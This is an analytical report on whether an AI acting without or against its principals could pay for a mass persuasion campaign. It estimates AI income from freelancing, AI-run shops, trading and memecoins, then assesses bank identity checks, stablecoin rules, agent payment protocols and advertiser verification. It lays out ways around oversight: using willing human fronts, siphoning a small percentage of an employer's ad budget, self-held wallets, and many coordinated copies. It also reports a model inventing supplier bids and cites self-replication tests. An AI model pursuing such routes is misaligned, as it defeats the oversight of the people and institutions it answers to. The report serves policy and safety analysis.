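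An AI could instead work through a person or small company, who might help willingly or might not know that their client is an AI. The helper would supply the bank account and sign the contracts. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could give human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money. But the helper would legally own the money in the account, and the AI couldn't sue a helper who kept it.

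An AI inside a funded organisation can fund a persuasion campaign most easily, because it can spend an existing budget through the organisation's accounts. The organisation may want the campaign, or the AI may be misusing money meant for something else.

Any of these AIs might also get money by theft or fraud, but the victims, their banks or the police might notice.

### How much it would need

The table gives the cost of showing an ad ten times to everyone in an audience. All the audience sizes except the national one are invented.

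| Audience | People | Cost at a $10 CPM | Cost at a $50 CPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American adults | 260 million | $26 million | $130 million |
| A profession | 200,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| A town | 50,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| A legislature's staff | 10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

These are minimum costs, because platforms show ads unevenly and charge more for narrow audiences. But even at $500 per 1,000 impressions, reaching the legislature's staff would cost only $50,000. The staff might be hard to persuade, since people who work in politics follow it closely and often have firm opinions.

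An AI with $100,000 could therefore advertise heavily to a town or a small profession, but it would have less than half a percent of what a national campaign costs.

### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the work. It used 240 real projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, animated videos and floor plans. Three trained evaluators compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a client would accept it (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

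In October 2025, the best agent matched the professionals on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Nobody paid the AIs for this work. The professionals had charged $143,991 in total, or about $600 per project, although half of the projects cost $200 or less. If a client pays only for acceptable work, the AI's average profit is:

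profit per attempt = (chance of acceptance × price) − computing cost

At $600 per project, Fable 5 would take in an average of $95 per attempt. The Center for AI Safety let it use up to $150 of computing on each project, so it would lose an average of about $55 on attempts that reached the limit. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, and Fable 5 would break even if the average cost were $95. Opus 4.8 would take in an average of $50 per attempt, the same as its computing limit. At the median price of $200 per project, Fable 5 would take in an average of $32 per attempt.

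An AI could do better by accepting only the jobs it is good at. Early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval. But AIs are poor judges of whether their work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators approved 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved would have disappointed a client. A freelancer who regularly delivered work like that would soon get poor reviews and fewer offers.

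The test also leaves out much of a freelancer's job. The AIs didn't have to open an account, find clients or negotiate, and the researchers excluded projects that required direct contact with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession. An AI could leave the parts of the job that the test leaves out to a helper, who would presumably want a share of the income.

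### Running a shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and made them check costs before quoting a price, and weeks with a loss became rare.

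The customers were mostly Anthropic's own employees, and humans delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The AI couldn't make payments, so a person checked every purchase. The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 from seven AI-run vending machines, before costs. Futurism reports that the AI running another machine, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The reporters then talked it into giving away its stock.

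As an experiment, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the computing to run Luna had cost about as much.

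The true loss was probably greater than $40,000, because Andon Labs almost certainly paid some of the shop's bills separately. Luna had spent a little under $60,000, which is the missing budget plus the revenue. Rent on the shop is $7,500 a month (News Anyway, *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores*, 2026), or $37,500 over five months. Rent and computing together come to $57,500, which would leave about $2,500 for all the stock, furniture and wages.

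Andon Labs also owns the business, signed the lease and formally employs the staff. Luna therefore operates inside a funded organisation, and its results are weak evidence of whether an AI could run a shop without one.

An AI-run café in Stockholm has had similar trouble making money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI's computing costs at least as much as the café takes in.

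AIs make more money in simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year of running vending machines with an average of $11,182, a record for the test. It reached that total partly by inventing bids from suppliers, which real suppliers might have discovered. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs, which built the simulation, that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The comparison is rough because Opus 5 had to compete with other machines.

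Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expects newer models to make the San Francisco shop profitable, and told KTVU that this was feasible within the three-year lease (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Project Vend's improvement supports his view, but a profitable corner shop would still earn far too little to pay for national advertising. Even with a profit of $100,000 a year, the shop would need 260 years to earn $26 million.

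### Trading

Trading requires no physical work, unlike running a shop, and a successful strategy can use large sums. In October and November 2025, the firm Nof1 held a contest, Alpha Arena, in which six AI models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost between 30% and 63%, and the six together lost more than a quarter of their money.

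A contest lasting a few weeks mostly measures luck, so Qwen's gain is weak evidence of skill. In a longer experiment, the Estonian newspaper Äripäev gave an AI a portfolio of real shares, which had lost about a quarter of its value by late November 2026 (*Tehisaru istub käed rüpes, kuigi portfellist on veerand läinud*, 2026). An anonymous blogger's automated AI portfolio did better over the same period.

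Nof1 and Äripäev supplied the money, so the AIs didn't have to raise any. Even with a 20% return every year, an AI that started with $10,000 would need about 43 years to reach $26 million. An AI with a rich backer could start with more money and get there sooner.

### Truth Terminal's wallet

The best-known AI with money of its own is Truth Terminal, a bot that posts jokes and odd prophecies on X. In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted. That October, an anonymous user created GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency token based on a joke), and sent some of the tokens to the wallet, according to Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*. Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, and its price rose sharply.

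Other people owned nearly all GOAT tokens. Some accounts gave the impression that the AI had made hundreds of millions of dollars, but that was the value of all the tokens together. When they were worth almost $300 million, the AI's wallet held just over $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. IQ.wiki reports that the wallet's 1.93 million GOAT tokens later reached a value of $832,000. Index.vn's headline puts the wallet at $40 million six months after Andreessen's gift, by which time other AI-themed tokens had appeared.

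Turning tokens into dollars lowers their price. Many cryptocurrency exchanges trade from a pool that holds a token and cash of equal value, and they set the price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of cash stays constant. Ignoring fees, a seller receives:

cash received = pool's cash × value of tokens / (pool's cash + value of tokens)

Suppose the pool held $5 million in cash. Selling $832,000 of tokens would bring in about $713,000, but selling $40 million of tokens would bring in only $4.4 million. The real market had several exchanges, and new buyers could have added cash, so the bot might have received more. But other owners might have rushed to sell when they saw the token's most famous promoter selling.

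At Synter's median price, $713,000 would buy about 53 million impressions, or one for every five American adults. That would be plenty for a campaign aimed at a town or a profession.

Truth Terminal couldn't have spent the money by itself. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, said that he managed the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. He also admitted that the bot was only partly autonomous and often relied on human discretion, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Truth Terminal is therefore an example of an AI working through a willing person.

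Another AI couldn't count on the same luck. Truth Terminal became famous because a billionaire noticed it, and bots that ask for money and get none go unreported. AI has also raised charitable donations in experiments, but only pennies per conversation (see "Turning reach into changed minds").

### Budgets that companies hand over

Companies rarely publish how much their AI agents can spend. Luna's limit is public because Andon Market is an experiment. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent had a company credit card and instructions to spend less than $100,000. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a service that lets other businesses put similar agents in charge. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that these agents can use email, phones and banking, though Pion is still a research preview with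 a waiting list.

Payment firms are preparing for more purchases by AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* describes a Google system that lets an agent complete a purchase without a human clicking to confirm it. PYMNTS expects banks to respond with spending limits, lists of approved sellers, and a rule that a human must confirm large payments. If companies adopt these controls, an agent might be free to buy office supplies but need permission for a $50,000 advertising order.

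Advertisers already let software manage much larger sums. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that spending through Meta's fully automated advertising tools had passed a rate of $60 billion a year. These tools select who sees an ad, set bids and can help create the ad. But the advertiser sets the budget and chooses the product, so the software can't spend the money on promoting something else, such as a tax policy.

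An organisation that wants the campaign could give its AI the whole budget, so the AI would not need to earn any money. Tom Steyer or Elon Musk, for example, could have let an AI agent spend hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, more than enough for national advertising.

An AI acting against its organisation's wishes could spend only money that nobody would miss. If it managed $10 million of advertising a year and misused 2%, the $200,000 would buy about 15 million impressions at Synter's median price. That is ample for reaching one profession, but it is only one impression for every 18 American adults. Copies of the AI in 500 companies with the same budget could together misuse $100 million a year, but they would have to coordinate, and hundreds of finance departments would have to overlook the spending, when any company that noticed could alert the others.

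### What is left after costs

Gross earnings overstate how much an AI can spend on persuasion. Luna's shop took in $20,000, which would buy about 1.5 million ad impressions, but the computing bill was also $20,000. An AI with no principal would have to pay such bills first, or it would stop running. A helper's share and any taxes would reduce the remainder.

More capable AIs should waste less computing power on failed work. There could also be very many of them, as in Karnofsky's scenario. If each of a million copies made a profit of $100 a year, together they would make $100 million a year.

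Competition would limit an AI's earnings, because rival AIs could do the same work. If a project costs an AI $50 in computing and clients pay $600, another AI's owner can offer to do it for $500, and a third owner for $400. The price keeps falling until it barely covers the computing. Competition also reduces trading profits, because the first AIs to spot an underpriced share buy it, which raises its price and leaves less profit for the rest.

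The table shows how many freelance projects an AI would have to attempt to clear $26 million. It uses Fable 5's acceptance rate and an invented rate of 80% for a better AI. The $50 computing cost and the lower price are also invented.

| Case | Accepted | Price | Computing | Profit per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $600 | $50 | $45 | 580,000 |
| Better AI | 80% | $600 | $50 | $430 | 60,000 |
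| Better AI, with competition | 80% | $100 | $50 | $30 | 870,000 |

*AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the data firm Vollna studied about 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025. Fable 5 would have to attempt more than a quarter as many projects to pay for one national campaign. The better AI would have to attempt fewer than 3% as many at today's price, but about 40% as many if competition pushed the price down to $100. At $62.50, it would make no profit.

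Prices on Upwork have begun to fall, but by much less than that. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average revenue per contract fell 13%. Total revenue from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. But revenue from basic AI tasks fell 28%, and Upwork said that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, which include most of the kinds of jobs an AI can do alone.

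OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work, but the finding could still be right, because clients may pay more for complicated projects while they stop paying for simple ones. However, the contracts mostly went to people who use AI, and an AI working alone might not win them. Huxiu's account suggests that the freelancers who gain are experienced and take responsibility for the result, which is difficult for an AI that can't sign a contract.

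Competition would limit an AI's earnings less if the AI were well ahead of its rivals. If an AI could do $600 projects at a cost of $50 each, and no other AI could do the same for a year, it could charge close to the human price during that year. Winning 60,000 bids would then pay for a national campaign. The AI would need many accounts or a large company to handle that much work, so an AI inside a funded organisation is much more likely to manage it than one acting alone. If several AIs became rich at about the same time and all wanted to persuade the public, they would bid against each other for advertising, and $26 million would no longer buy ten showings for every adult.

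## What identity checks on payments require, and where they stop

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and some other financial firms to identify the person or company responsible for an account, but not the person or AI that decides how to spend the money in it. An AI acting alone would therefore struggle to open a bank account, but one with a willing human partner could use that person's account, often without giving the bank a reason to object.

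### From a name to a frozen account

Most countries base their rules on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The recommendations aren't law, so each country has to write its own. The main American law is the Bank Secrecy Act. In the European Union, Regulation 2024/1624 will replace much of the existing national law from 10 July 2027. The details differ, but a bank goes through roughly the same steps everywhere:

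1. It identifies the customer. An American bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number before it opens an account, then checks them against documents or other records.
2. If the customer is a company, the bank looks for its beneficial owners.
3. It compares the names with sanctions lists, such as those of the United Nations, the EU and the US Treasury.
4. It monitors payments and looks for any that don't fit what it knows about the customer. A hairdresser who suddenly received $300,000 from abroad would stand out.
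5. It reports suspicions to the authorities without telling the customer. American banks have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days. EU law sets no minimum.
6. It freezes money when the law requires it. An American bank must block a sanctioned person's property immediately, and a court can order it to hand over the proceeds of crime.

A report of suspicion doesn't freeze anything by itself, although a bank that has lost confidence in a customer can close the account.

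Lawmakers wrote these rules to catch criminals, terrorists and people under sanctions. An AI that earned money from legal work and spent it on legal advertising would be none of these. Its bank might ask about unusual payments, receive accurate invoices and have nothing to report.

### How a bank finds a company's owner

American banks have to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, and the new EU regulation uses the same threshold. Indirect ownership counts. Suppose Maria owns 40% of a small design company, and a holding company owns the other 60%. John owns half of the holding company, so his share of the design company is:

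60% × 50% = 30%

The bank records both Maria and John. Someone who owned a tenth of the holding company would have a 6% share, which is too small to record.

American banks also have to identify one individual who runs the company, such as its chief executive. Under FATF's standard, a bank that finds nobody who owns or otherwise controls the company has to record a senior manager instead. Banks therefore nearly always record the name of a human.

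The legal definitions of a beneficial owner cover only humans, so an AI could choose the design company's clients, set its prices and spend its profits without appearing anywhere in the bank's records. Maria and John could still truthfully answer all of the bank's standard questions about ownership.

### Who has to check, and who doesn't

KYC duties apply mainly to firms that hold or move other people's money. The table gives the general position in the United States.

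| Who | Must they identify their customers? |
|---|---|
| Bank or card issuer | Yes |
| Payment firm that transmits money | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Yes |
| Stablecoin issuer | Yes, but only customers who deal with it directly |
| Company selling advertising | Generally no |
| Creator or freelancer receiving a fee | No |
| Person using a self-held wallet | No |

A self-held wallet is software or a device that lets someone control cryptocurrency without a company holding it for them.

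Sellers do have a few duties. US sanctions bind ordinary businesses as well as banks, and an American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash has to report who paid it. From July 2027, businesses in the EU may not accept more than €10,000 in cash. But online advertisers don't pay in cash. An advertising platform can mostly rely on its customers' banks to have identified them, although many platforms also verify advertisers themselves (see "Checks outside the payment system").

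### Who keeps a list of owners

A bank's record of who owns a company is private. In 2021 the US Congress tried to create a central record by requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to report.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state still have to report, but they don't have to name American owners. Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them. An investigator can therefore often find out who owns a Delaware company, but may first have to work out where it banks.

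EU countries keep central registers of company owners, and banks have to report any mismatch between the register and what a customer tells them. This makes it quicker to trace a company that pays for advertising. But the register would show the same names as the bank's records, so neither would reveal that an AI was running Maria and John's company.

### New American rules for stablecoins

Stablecoins matter here because software can easily hold and send them. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, allows only approved firms to issue stablecoins for payments and treats those firms as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act.

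Most of the detail is in separate rules, some of which are still pending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a banking regulator, completed its rule in October (Mayer Brown, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking*, 2026). The other dates in the table come from Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), Keely's *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (2026), and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

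| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on issuing without approval | Starts on 18 January 2027 | Legal 500 |
| OCC rule on reserves, capital and redemption | Final; starts on 18 January 2027 | Mayer Brown |
| Rule on money laundering and sanctions | Awaiting final White House approval | Keely |
| Rule on identifying customers | Proposed; final version expected in 2027, with compliance 12 months later | Troutman Pepper Locke |
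| Ban on exchanges dealing in non-compliant stablecoins | Starts on 18 July 2028 | Legal 500 |

The proposed identification rule would require a stablecoin issuer to collect much the same details as a bank does before opening an account, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FinCEN, banking agencies propose customer ID requirements for stablecoins* (2026). For a company, the issuer would record the date of formation instead of a date of birth. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* adds that issuers would have to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers.

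These duties would reach few of the people who use stablecoins. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposal on money laundering and sanctions from FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, explains that many issuers deal directly with only a few large firms, such as exchanges. Those firms then pass the tokens on to everyone else. Regulators considered making issuers check everyone who holds their tokens but provisionally rejected this as unfeasible, according to Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026).

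Stablecoin issuers would have more power to freeze tokens than to identify their holders. Under the GENIUS Act, an issuer must be technically able to block transactions and must obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy tokens. FinCEN and OFAC note that some issuers can already stop a wallet from moving their tokens, even if they have never dealt with its holder. In June 2025, American prosecutors asked a court for more than $225 million in stablecoins that they linked to investment fraud. That is over eight times the $26 million price of the national campaign in "What advertising reach costs".

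To freeze an AI's stablecoins, a government would still need to know which wallet held them and have a legal reason to act. Investigators can follow tokens from wallet to wallet on a public blockchain, so they could fairly easily find a wallet that received stolen money, but one that received fees for design work would look like millions of others.

### Following $100,000 to an advertising bill

Suppose an AI does $100,000 of design work and wants to spend the money on advertising. The table compares using Maria and John's company, which has a bank account, with using a self-held stablecoin wallet.

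| Step | Company bank account | Self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|
| A client pays for the work | The client's bank and the company's bank have both identified their customers, and they screen and monitor the payment | An exchange identifies the client who buys the stablecoins, and may have to record whom the client says the payment is for |
| The money waits | The bank monitors the account and can close it | The issuer can freeze the tokens but doesn't know who holds them |
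| The AI buys advertising | The bank screens and monitors the payment | The platform wants dollars, so an exchange identifies whoever sells the tokens |
| The platform shows the ads | No KYC check | No KYC check |

Every identity check on the bank account leads to the company, Maria or John. None of the banks has to ask who did the work or chose the advertisement.

The AI can receive and hold money in the wallet without identifying itself, but it meets an identity check when it tries to spend the money, because the large advertising platforms generally charge cards and bank accounts. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues more generally that most hiring and purchasing still depends on regulated finance, so governments can watch the places where people exchange crypto for ordinary money.

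Unlike advertising platforms, some creators and freelancers accept stablecoins directly. FinCEN and OFAC cite a payment from a self-held wallet to a seller as an example of activity in which the stablecoin's issuer takes part only through its software. When a creator later sells the tokens for dollars, the exchange identifies the creator, not the sponsor. An AI without a human partner could therefore pay creators more easily than it could buy advertising, though it would have to find creators willing to accept tokens from a stranger.

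### How AI agents pay

Payment firms have begun to build systems for purchases by AI agents, and these handle identity in very different ways.

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay let an AI agent pay with a customer's existing card. The agent receives a digital token in place of the card number, and the customer can limit what it buys. A bank has already identified the customer, so the purchase has a known human or company behind it.

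Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules that can work with cards or other payment methods. The user signs a digital mandate specifying what the agent may buy, for example two concert tickets for at most $200. The seller and the payment firm can check the signature before accepting the order. The mandate proves that someone authorised the purchase, but it is still the user's bank or card issuer that knows who the user is.

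The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, doesn't need an account with the seller. It uses an old web code, number 402, that means "payment required":

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a page of data.
2. The website replies with code 402, a price and a wallet address.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in stablecoins, and sends its request again.
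4. The website checks the payment and delivers the data.

If the agent's wallet belongs to an exchange, the exchange has identified its owner. If the agent uses a self-held wallet, possibly nobody has.

So far, agents don't seem to buy much in any of these ways. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June discussion among lawyers, academics and others. According to the opening presentation, x402 had reportedly handled over 150 million transactions, but activity had since fallen sharply, perhaps because incentives had inflated the early numbers. OpenAI had also withdrawn a pilot that let people buy things inside its chatbot.

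### Whose payment it is

In another Bank of England staff post, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, Munday (2026) writes that an AI agent always needs a human to deploy it, and that whoever deploys it remains legally responsible for what it does. This is a reasonable description of the law, but the responsible person may have no control over the agent. If an AI escaped from its operator and kept trading from a self-held wallet, the operator might be liable for payments they couldn't stop or even see.

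An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own money. Clifford Chance reports that the law doesn't recognise a blockchain payment between two wallets if neither belongs to a person or company. The tokens would still move, so an AI with no principal could spend stablecoins it doesn't legally own, but it couldn't sue a seller who took them and delivered nothing.

The law is also unclear when an agent has a principal but goes beyond its instructions. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking him to confirm. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that under British payment rules, the parties would have to establish whether the agent had exceeded its authority before deciding who should bear the loss. That is fairly easy to establish for the egg purchase, but it would be harder if a company had told its agent to "improve our reputation" and the agent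 had spent $200,000 promoting a political cause.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), traces these problems to the assumption in banks' identity checks and login procedures that a human approves each payment. When an AI agent makes the payment, the bank has to know which software is acting, who sent it, and whether that person wanted this particular payment.

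### Proposals to identify agents

Several writers want banks to add "know your agent" checks to their know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Gorelov suggests in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that a bank should verify an agent's origin and owner, assess its risk, and keep monitoring what it does. He thinks existing rules might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer.

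Clifford Chance describes a way to link an agent to a person. The person would sign a digital credential for their agent, and the agent would show it whenever it paid. The agent wouldn't need a legal identity of its own, and the method would work even for agents that existed for only a few minutes. This is useful because software can create millions of wallets in seconds, far too many for anyone to check one at a time. The technology exists, but few people use it yet.

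Denton would go further and treat agents' money differently from people's. Governments could require wallets that agents control to be registered, cap how much they spend, restrict what they buy, and prepare to cut them off in an emergency. He likes that governments could later relax these limits if agents turned out to be harmless.

It isn't settled who would impose such rules. Munday asks whether a central body should require agents to have identities. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* says the IMF note calls on regulators to demand verifiable identities linked to legal entities, though Davidovic and Tourpe themselves say they aren't recommending particular policies. Some people at the roundtable expected sellers to decide instead, by choosing which agents to accept.

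How much these proposals would reduce AI persuasion depends on who is behind the AI. If sellers refused every agent without a credential, an AI with no principal couldn't buy from them, but an AI with a willing human partner still could, because the partner would sign a credential for it.

The proposals might do most to restrain an AI that misuses its employer's money. If the employer capped the agent's spending at $10,000 a month, the agent could misuse at most $120,000 in a year. Restricting what the agent buys would help less, because an agent that manages a company's advertising needs permission to pay Meta and Google, and the bank can't tell from the payment whether the ad promotes shoes or a tax policy.

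### How well the checks work

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could pass a simple simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check by themselves. The test was part of *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, which covers 20 types of task that an AI would need to complete to copy itself across the internet and stay running. The models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the KYC check. The institute concluded that AIs would face significant barriers to using ordinary finance without human help.

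This result is already old, since the best model in the *RepliBench* paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The institute expected scores on the KYC task to improve substantially as models got better at making images. In December 2025 it reported that the leading models succeeded on about 60% of its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. Those are averages across many tasks, so they don't show how often a model passed the identity check. The simulated check was also simpler than a real bank's, since a bank can keep asking questions after it opens an account. By late 2026, AIs may no longer fail such checks, but passing a simulated one may not be enough to keep a real account open.

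Some identity checks seem to be weak even when no AI is involved. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards say these firms should identify the people behind the companies they create. In 48% of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for any. Firms in places known as tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries.

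The researchers didn't go on to form the companies, so some firms might have asked for identification later. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and many countries have since tightened their rules. Its most important limitation for this question is that a company still needs a bank account to pay an advertising bill, and the bank has to do its own checks before it opens one.

The two studies suggest that an AI would find it easier to get a company than a bank account, and that a human partner would help with both. The partner could open an account with their own passport, without needing forged documents or an anonymous company.

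### What a willing human changes

The case against relying on know-your-customer (KYC) checks is that a bank can carry out every check correctly and still serve an AI. Suppose Maria owns a company and buys whatever advertising an AI recommends. Her passport is real, her name is on no sanctions list, and her company pays its taxes. The bank sees her as a customer who takes advice, as most business owners do.

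A defender of know-your-customer (KYC) checks would reply that they still create a record, make someone liable, allow governments to freeze money, and draw attention to large payments. Denton argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, because a few large firms handle most payments and it is enough for those firms to make unwanted activity difficult. One of his examples of what financial access makes possible is an AI buying social media advertising to change people's opinions of AI.

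The trail is useful once somebody starts to investigate. If a journalist or a platform became suspicious of a campaign, police could get a court order for the bank's records, find Maria and ask her who wrote the ads. But KYC does little to start an investigation. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. Even if Maria's bank filed one, it might go unread until the campaign was over.

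Liability would deter some helpers more than others. Someone who lied to a bank about who owned a company would risk prosecution. Maria hasn't lied, and in most cases buying legal advertising on a computer program's advice isn't a crime. She might be breaking election law, depending on what the ads say and where the money came from, but that law is separate from KYC rules. A helper who doesn't know their client is an AI would have even less reason to worry.

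Governments can freeze money quickly, but only for reasons set out in law, such as fraud, theft and sanctions. Persuading people usually isn't one of them. Freezing money therefore works best against an AI that stole its budget or works for a sanctioned government, and worst against one that earned its money honestly and has an honest partner.

### Whether size attracts attention

Banks may examine larger sums more closely, and this is the most promising part of the reply. If they do, know-your-customer (KYC) checks could limit a large campaign even though a small one would pass unnoticed.

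Suppose Maria's company spends the same amount on advertising every month, and there is a fixed chance at the end of each month that the bank closes the account. On average, the campaign spends:

total before closure = monthly spending / monthly chance of closure

The table uses invented chances and assumes that the campaign ends when the account closes.

| Monthly spending | Monthly chance of closure | Average total before closure |
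|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 5% | $4 million |
| $400,000 | 5% | $8 million |
| $400,000 | 10% | $4 million |
| $400,000 | 20% | $2 million |

If the bank is no more likely to close the account at $400,000 a month than at $200,000, doubling the budget doubles what the campaign can spend in total, so money is still the limit. If the chance of closure also doubles, the campaign can buy no more advertising in total than before, and the bank's scrutiny is the limit. If the chance more than doubles, the campaign can buy less advertising with the larger budget than with the smaller one.

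Banks don't publish figures that would show which row is closest to the truth. A design company that had earned $100,000 a year and suddenly spent $400,000 a month would probably have to explain where the money came from. One that grew over several years, with real clients and tax returns, would have a good explanation. An AI that expected this scrutiny might therefore need time more than money.

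Adding partners would also make the arrangement more likely to be exposed, even if the banks noticed nothing. If each partner had a 5% chance of telling somebody about it, a campaign with one partner would have a 95% chance of staying secret, one with ten about 60%, and one with fifty about 8%.

Monitoring may also get harder as agents become common. Banks' fraud systems treat payments that look automated as suspicious, and Clifford Chance report that nobody has a satisfactory way to adapt them to customers who use agents legitimately. Banks that keep the old settings will block many honest purchases, but if they loosen them, a payment chosen by an AI will stand out less. Davidovic and Tourpe also suggest human approval of large payments. This would help a company notice if its own agent was misusing money, but it would not block the payment in Maria's case, because she would approve it.

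Large spending attracts the least attention when a funded organisation wants the campaign. Its bank expects large advertising bills, and doubling them before an election would look normal. If an AI had chosen every ad in Rick Jackson's $203 million campaign for governor of Georgia, know-your-customer (KYC) rules wouldn't have required his bank to find out.

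## Checks outside the payment system

The checks imposed by platforms, election laws and business partners mostly concern who is paying for a message. A registered company with a real person to sign for it can usually answer truthfully, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Only a few rules would stop a persuader with plenty of money and a valid card, and most of those concern elections.

Maria's company is a useful test case because it is real and buys whatever advertising an AI recommends. Suppose it has $10 million to spend on changing Americans' minds about a tax policy, and its bank does not object.

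### What advertisers have to prove

Google is phasing in verification for all advertisers, according to its *Advertiser verification*. It selects some sooner, for example because they behave suspiciously or sell financial services. An organisation may have to provide its registration papers and a government photo ID, according to *Document requirements for advertiser verification*. Google may also ask about the organisation's products and its links with other businesses, and *Verify your business operations* gives the organisation 30 days to answer.

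Maria could supply all of this. Google would then publish her company's name and location, its ads, and when and where they ran. Google suspends advertisers who give false information, but Maria has no reason to lie. Verification identifies the organisation that is advertising but doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose the ads.

Much of what outsiders know about Meta's checks comes from internal documents that Reuters obtained. Its prize-winning articles appear in full in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. To buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram, customers needed only a user account with a name and date of birth, which Meta might never have checked. Political advertisers in the United States have had to show valid ID and confirm an American address since 2018. Meta applies the same rule to American ads about issues such as immigration, health and the economy,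 so Maria would have to identify herself and put her company's name on the tax ads. Google's extra rules for American election ads mostly cover candidates, officeholders, parties and ballot measures.

TikTok has refused political ads since 2019 and forbids creators to take money for political posts. Maria's tax campaign probably couldn't buy advertising there at any price. But Frontier Media reportedly paid $4 per 1,000 views for videos favourable to James Talarico, which suggests that TikTok doesn't catch every paid post.

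### What Reuters found at Meta

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Reuters published both figures in November 2025.

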